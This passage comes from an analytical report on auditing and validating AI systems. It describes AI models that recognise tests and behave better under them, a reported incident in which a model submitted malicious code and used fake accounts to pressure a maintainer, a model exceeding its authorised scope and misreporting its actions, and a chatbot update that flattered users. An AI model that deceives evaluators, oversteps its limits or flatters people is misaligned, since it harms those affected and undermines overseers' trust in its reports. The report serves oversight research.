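How a target learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Some targets had learned from documents describing the behaviour, others from example conversations. Across all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Marks and colleagues also began by training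 their target on documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier kinds of target.

Nobody knows which of these groups is most like a commercial model with an accidental aim. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. An aim that emerged gradually throughout training could be more spread out, and so harder to find than any in their collection.

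A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, before testing a new detection method on them. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unaltered Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 qualified. The method worked on all seven, but so small a sample is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

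### Repair once someone has described the fault

The prospects for fixing a fault look better once someone has identified it precisely. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

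The word "well-characterized" in the title is important because each failure came with a measure, so an agent could try a repair, see whether the score improved, and try again. The lender's 3.7-point shift by religion is also well-characterized, because anyone can measure it by comparing paired applications. If nobody has described a hidden aim, an agent has no score to improve. Even with a measure, the lender would want to check the repaired model on cases that weren't used in the repair, since a model can learn to score well without losing the underlying fault.

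These results suggest that finding and describing a fault is now the harder part of diagnosis, at least for small models. They also make better detection more valuable, because a good description is likely to lead to a repair.

### When a model recognises the test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in real use. A model shows test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, when it notices that it is probably being tested. Testers often use invented scenarios, which have giveaways such as a generic company name or a temptation that appears a little too conveniently. Models also train on a lot of text about how people test AI.

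Models now recognise tests much more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later saw so much recognition in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026).

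There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this effect in a model they had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from its written reasoning. When they inserted such thoughts in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Part of the apparent benefit of the training may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

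The rule of three shows how much this could matter. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise carry any information. Let *r* be the share of tests that it recognises. A clean run of *n* tests then gives a bound of

*p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *r*))

With 300 tests and *r* at 0.96, only the 12 tests that the model did not recognise count. The approximation is a little rough for so few tests. The exact bound is 22%, compared with 1% if the model had recognised none of the 300. At the same *r*, a 1% bound would require 7,500 tests.

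This is a worst case. AISI's 96% counts the cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is much weaker than concluding that it was in one and acting differently as a result. The model in the 2025 experiments still took covert actions in 13.2% of cases when researchers did not interfere with its thoughts about testing, so those tests revealed the problem but understated it. A proper estimate would also require knowing how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it suspects one nearly everywhere, its behaviour in tests may be quite a good guide to its behaviour at work.

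Anthropic publishes a narrower measure. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because someone deciding how far to trust the audit needs to know the size of the effect more than how often the model recognises a test.

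### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a model behaved much worse while believing it was in a simulation. AISI was testing models' hacking skills and had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The test also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

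On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 9 of the 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in all, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

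In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode for AISI in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It was right that the network was simulated, but the people were real.

The replay is good evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake and would have stopped had it known that the people were real. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other models, including some from other developers, gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

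The replay did not establish why the model attacked. Its written reasoning mentioned a simulation, but a model's stated reasons can differ from the computation behind its behaviour, as they did for its predecessor's arithmetic. The replays were also simulations, so the model may not have believed the claim that the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because otherwise any bad behaviour in a test could be dismissed on that basis.

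Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the attacks declined, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The decline could come from better training or from the models getting better at recognising tests, and we would expect either to lower the attack rate in a simulation.

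AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing. Tighter controls are clearly right, but they make validation harder. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a test without it is less like real use and may be easier for a model to recognise.

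### Whether looking inside can settle the matter

If a model can behave differently in tests, one response is to examine its internal activity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as more ordinary flaws, and set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cited Marks and colleagues' exercise as an early sign of progress, since some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

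That exercise is weak support for such an ambitious goal, because the same teams also had the training data. The underlying argument is stronger: a scan would provide evidence separate from the model's behaviour, so a model that had learned to behave well in tests would not automatically pass it.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). Nanda mainly argued that current tools capture only part of what goes on inside a model, and capture it with errors. Finding signs of deception is still informative, but an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the model is honest or the tools missed the relevant part. Nanda did not think black-box methods were reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

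Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. A tool that detects most problems would be extremely useful, but it could not show that a particular model has none. The main question is how much a buyer or regulator wants to conclude from a clean scan. Nanda has the better argument there, for much the same reason that a clean run of tests never brings the upper bound on failures down to zero. Scans don't even have an equivalent of the rule of three, because nobody knows what fraction of possible deceptions a given tool would reveal.

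Anthropic's own researchers have since moved closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey explained the team's change of priorities in December 2026 by saying that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were proving tractable. Anthropic was already building these tools into monitors for models in use, but Lindsey said the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

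Test recognition nevertheless strengthens the case for giving outside auditors white-box access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need it because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, which an auditor who sees only the text would miss. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can look for signs of recognition, suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used this kind of intervention on an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

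In AuditBench, altering models to make them more honest led some of them to report faults they did not have. A change in behaviour after such an intervention may therefore be a side effect of disturbing the model, rather than evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. An auditor could partly check this by making disturbances of the same size in unrelated directions and seeing whether they have the same effect.

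### Grading audits by access

A buyer learns very little from the word "audited" if audits with different access support different conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences explicit. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises each level.

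| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, including interviews with staff |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, with the aim of detecting possible deception |

The proposal treats AAL-1 as a baseline that developers of the most advanced models should seek immediately, with AAL-2 as their next goal.

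The levels grade how deeply an auditor looked, so a model could do badly in an AAL-4 audit or well in an AAL-1 audit. They therefore suit risk-tiered rules, which could require AAL-1 for one tier and AAL-3 for another. The hospital could also ask a provider which level of audit supported its claims. At present, it would have to read the audit report closely to find out, if the provider published one.

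Long audits are hard to reconcile with frequent model releases. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had published test results for Mythos 5.2. An audit lasting years therefore has to assess the company's practices instead of a single set of weights. These practices include how the company trains models, how it responds to bad test results and whether its staff can raise concerns. Such an audit provides useful but indirect evidence about the model that the hospital runs.

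More access also creates more ways for weights and secrets to leak. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix relating kinds of access to the risks they create. It covers closed models and independent evaluators, but not government regulators. Developers have a legitimate interest in limiting who can see their weights, but they also have an incentive to overstate the danger. A published matrix could help outsiders judge whether a developer's refusal to grant access is justified.

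Little evidence yet supports the levels. The studies of planted behaviours suggest that extra access helps some auditors with some models, but can distract an auditor who does not know how to use it. Researchers could test the scheme directly by giving teams different levels of access to the same altered and normal models, then comparing their discoveries and false alarms. Until someone does this, a higher level is better understood as an opportunity to find more than as a measured increase in reliability.

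### A model that failed

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, in the entertainment news site TheWrap). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

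The decision rested on results from two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at accurately reporting its actions. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable, because any weakness in the tests applies to both models. The comparison can still mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other.

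OpenAI did not need to understand why the model deceived to decide against releasing it, just as the lender can refuse a model on a scanner's alarm alone. It is usually easier to act on a bad result than to trust a good one. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would have had the harder task of working out whether it passed because it was honest or because it had recognised the tests.

Withholding a release also does not restrict use inside the company, where a model may have access to valuable code and systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, along with monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning.

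The episode is evidence that test results can stop a commercially important product. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because OpenAI designed the tests, set the passing threshold and judged the result. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, place duties on providers of the most capable models, but an outsider would still have needed the kind of access described in the higher assurance levels to find out how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing, or by how much earlier models had passed.

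## Two faults in consumer chatbots and how they were traced

Rules usually treat everyday chatbots as low-risk. The EU AI Act, for example, mainly requires their providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. When it later faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, it made the opposite decision. A few months after the GPT-4o update, Anthropic's Claude began giving some people worse answers, for reasons that took weeks to find. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which show how hard diagnosis can be even for a company with full access to its own model.

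### An update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

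A new signal can reverse what training encourages even if it has a small weight. Suppose that flattery costs an answer 1 point on the main signal but earns it 3 points from users. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback has 0.2, flattery changes the total score by

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

and training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is +0.2, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

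The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release, and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

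The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, the same bias would affect both the training and the trial. The expert testers' impressions, which did not depend on what users liked, were the only warning sign in OpenAI's account of its checks before the release.

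By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without knowing the cause because it had kept a version that worked.

OpenAI had good evidence that the update caused the problem, but much less about which part of the update was responsible. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer, more cautious account three days later gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. A firmer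 answer would require retraining the model with different changes left out, and even three changes allow eight combinations. OpenAI's account does not report any such experiment.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even without precise measurements. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the promise had some effect. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, stressed that the model had not gone rogue, so OpenAI was now willing to cancel a release over more ordinary faults. But OpenAI had test results showing the problem, which made the decision easier than the one in 2025, when it had only its testers' unease.

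### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced Claude's problems that August and September to the software and hardware that run the model, not to its training.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September |
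| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; reversed between 4 and 12 September for Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Conversations that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had many misrouted messages and good reason to complain, while others saw nothing wrong. The share of requests misrouted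 peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding model may write a faulty line and then correct it, so the final program still passes. The tests were also noisy. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's server change.

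Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Asking users to submit examples is a better remedy than removing these limits, which protect people who discuss their health or finances with a chatbot. Specific reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the faults.

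The three faults left different kinds of evidence. One produced a distinctive symptom, foreign characters in English answers. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused it. Anthropic fixed the routing fault by correcting the rules that assigned requests to servers. It also developed tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones.

The token selection fault was harder to trace. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and the top one was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, unaware that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut occasionally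 returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs.

That program is strong evidence that the bug was real, but it doesn't show every model the bug affected. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports consistent with the bug, and its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added that model to the incident on 12 September. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

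None of these faults was in Claude's weights, so an auditor with white-box access could have examined the weights for months without finding any of them. Validating the service that people use therefore takes more than validating the model.

### Faults that are hard to measure

A stray Thai greeting is plainly a mistake, but flattery is harder to define. If someone describes a plan to leave a steady job, careful readers could disagree about whether an encouraging answer is kind or reckless. Without an agreed correct answer, a tester has no simple way to count errors.

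A fault is much easier to diagnose when it can be counted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

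The investigators then compared training answers with and without the creature words for the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the setting OpenAI rewarded. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because later training reused answers the model had written itself. This diagnosis is much more convincing than the one for sycophancy, but it came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training.

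Random variation can hide even a fault that can be counted. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most likely token, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that commercial services still give varying answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1.

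Providers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% in earlier work by Thinking Machines Lab. That is a large slowdown to accept on every request, but it could be worthwhile on a few machines during an investigation.

Otherwise, a tester has to average over many runs. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on a share *p*₁ of tasks before a fault and *p*₂ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

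*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent tasks for each version. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900.

Detecting a fault takes many more tasks when it affects only some users. Suppose that a request sent to the wrong server succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall success falls only to 79.84%, and detecting the drop takes about 980,000 tasks per version. If 16% do, it takes about 2,600. For a single user whose requests all go to the wrong server, it takes about 80. The 20-point drop is an assumption, but the comparison helps explain how users could be right about a fault that the company's averages did not show.

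### Several changes at once

Companies usually change several things at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes another set of three faults, this time in Claude Code and related products.

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the tool seem frozen. Users said it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
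2. On 26 March, it changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn too, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Answers got shorter, but coding got worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

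Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test had also missed the memory bug, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers said they had cancelled subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

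Anthropic found the third fault by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop. Each version of a prompt needs only another round of tests, but finding the cause of GPT-4o's flattery the same way would have required repeated training. This probably helps explain why OpenAI qualified its explanation with "we believe".

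*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding tool. The team removed more than 60 optional settings to narrow down the possible causes, and put all OpenAI employees on the same setup as customers. It found no large problem that explained a steady decline, but it did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

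In January 2026, an outside developer reported another cause, in the part of Codex that runs on users' computers. According to the developer's own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the cause had been in released versions since 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI had searched hard and reported openly, so its failure to find a single cause was reasonable evidence, though not proof, that there wasn't one.

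### Diagnosis from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI knew what they had changed, but a deployer such as the lender may not know that anything has changed, because a provider can alter a model and keep selling access to it under the same name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to check. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to its likeliest next tokens. The researchers sent a model the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these values. They repeated this and averaged the values for each token over two periods. The test statistic is

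*S* = average over tokens of |mean in first period − mean in second period|

Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a large *S* suggests a real change. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at one OpenAI model's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model a short mathematics test. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

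The researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They set a high threshold for flagging a change, so they probably missed smaller ones. None of the suspected changes were in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

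Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Running downloaded weights protects the lender from them, but renting the same model from a hosting company does not. Such changes are also a problem for regulators who assess a service once and assume it stays the same.

Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned the probabilities that this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, so that a slight change to the model shows up in its answers. This approach needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best black-box method.

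These methods can alert the lender but cannot identify the cause. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that a deployer cannot easily distinguish new weights from a new safety policy, a change in the servers or ordinary randomness. In their small experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed a safety test the next, which they took to suggest an unannounced change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

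They recommend that deployers write down what the model must do, test each kind of risk separately and review any failure before adopting an update. For example, a company might require 95% of its database code to pass and allow no security violations. Separate tests help because the average can improve even when an update introduces a serious fault. However, a deployer cannot refuse an update if the provider has already changed the model without changing its name. It can only notice the change and switch, so it needs an alternative ready.

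### Adding up small harms

Rules that set tiers by use put most chatbots near the bottom because one bad answer usually does little damage. But the total harm also depends on how many people use the system:

total harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × cost of each harm

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose hospitals use a high-tier system 100,000 times, one use in 100,000 causes a death, and we value preventing a death at $10 million. Suppose also that people send a chatbot a billion requests, and one answer in a hundred wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time.

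Hospital system: 100,000 × 1/100,000 × $10 million = $10 million

Chatbot: 1 billion × 1/100 × $1 = $10 million

The totals are equal, although the average harm per use is $100 in the hospital and one cent for the chatbot. A billion requests is not many for a popular product. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each sent two requests, that would make a billion.

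A chatbot can also cause grave harm on rare occasions, so this comparison could hold even for people who do not think that any amount of wasted time adds up to a death. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which makes such cases plausible. Nobody knows how often a request leads to a death, but if one in 100 million did, a billion requests would lead to ten deaths, compared with one in the hospitals, even though each hospital use is a thousand times as dangerous.

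Risk tiers based on how much harm a single use can cause therefore require too little when a system has a huge number of users and one fault can reach most of them at once, as was true of the GPT-4o update.

The main objection is that heavy checks on every minor use would cost more than the harm they prevent, which is true of many checks. Paying someone 50 cents to review each of the billion answers would cost $500 million and prevent at most $10 million of wasted time. If the billion requests came through 100,000 small businesses, requiring each to spend $1,000 on an assessment would cost $100 million. Checks also delay improvements, which is a loss if the new version is better.

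But the objection is much weaker against checks that a provider can run once for everyone. If a test for sycophancy cost $1 million and prevented a fifth of the $10 million in harm, it would prevent twice as much harm as it cost. The extra effort in the bottom tier should therefore go mainly into shared checks by providers, not paperwork for every office that uses a chatbot to draft e-mails.

Testing before release can miss rare harms, however. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm that occurs more than once in 100 million requests would take 300 million tests in which it never occurs. Gradual release is an easier way to limit the damage. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of its users for the first few days, the update would have reached about 5 million people a week instead of 500 million. This would have helped only if OpenAI had also checked for flattery, since its earlier trial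 users had liked it. In 2026, Anthropic adopted gradual releases, broader tests and a waiting period for changes that might make Claude Code less capable.

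## AI tools that write clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Their main safeguard is that a clinician is supposed to approve each note before it enters the patient's record. Paying people to check every answer from a chatbot would cost far more than it saved, but in medicine this check is already part of the clinician's job. Whether regulators ask for anything more depends largely on what the provider says the tool is for.

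### From speech to a signed record

An AI scribe typically works in four steps.

1. *Recording.* A phone or another microphone captures the conversation, sometimes with several people talking.
2. *Transcription.* A speech recognition model turns the sound into text and may label who said what.
3. *Drafting.* A language model turns the transcript into a note, usually following a template. It may also write referral letters or suggest clinical codes.
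4. *Review.* The clinician corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the record.

Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash. The microphone may miss the remark, or the transcription model may write the name of another drug. The drafting model may leave out the rash, attribute it to the daughter sitting beside her, or add a reaction that nobody described. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also lists the risk that a tool records a hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. If the doctor signs a note containing an error, colleagues who were not in the room have little reason to doubt it, and a model that later summarises the patient's notes for the next shift will probably repeat the error.

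*For the record* (2026), a review of AI note-writing tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription must accurately record what people said, while writing a note requires judgement about what to leave out. A note based on a perfect transcript can therefore still be dangerous.

Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Plausible inventions are more dangerous. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper speech model added phrases or sentences nobody had spoken to about 1% of the recordings tested in 2023. Over a third of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The 1% rate is now out of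 date, but a drafting model that receives only a transcript still cannot check whether a plausible sentence was spoken.

### The same tool under two sets of rules

In the United States, device rules apply to software only if its intended use makes it a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for administrative support of healthcare facilities. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives "facilitating clinical documentation" as an example of an administrative function. The paper set no policy, but its example suggests that an ordinary AI scribe falls outside the device rules.

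A scribe that also suggests diagnoses or treatments might still escape those rules as decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, sets out four conditions from the law:

- the software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results;
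- it supports a health professional's decision without directing it;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that advises patients remains a device. Software for urgent decisions does too, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

The guidance includes one example close to an AI scribe, software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the software meets the other conditions, and a professional reviews and finalises the result. If the same software also analyses the scan, the FDA treats it as a device. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), welcomed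 the example but found it still unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools.

An opaque model can in principle meet the fourth condition. At a town hall meeting in March, an FDA official explained that a function based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026). A provider can describe its data and test results without explaining the model's computation. The FDA also considers it helpful to show how the model applied its logic to a particular patient, which is harder.

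NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025 and has since replaced it with a second version. A product that uses generative AI to summarise is probably a medical device, but one that only transcribes probably is not, because a qualified user can easily verify the text. Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, noted that the 2025 version matched the position of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on summaries used for a medical purpose.

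| What the tool does | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the conversation | Probably administrative | Probably not a device |
| Summarises it in a draft note | Probably administrative, but not settled | Probably a device |
| Adds a diagnosis for a doctor to review | Can escape device rules on certain conditions | A device |
| Analyses a scan to reach a diagnosis | A device | A device |

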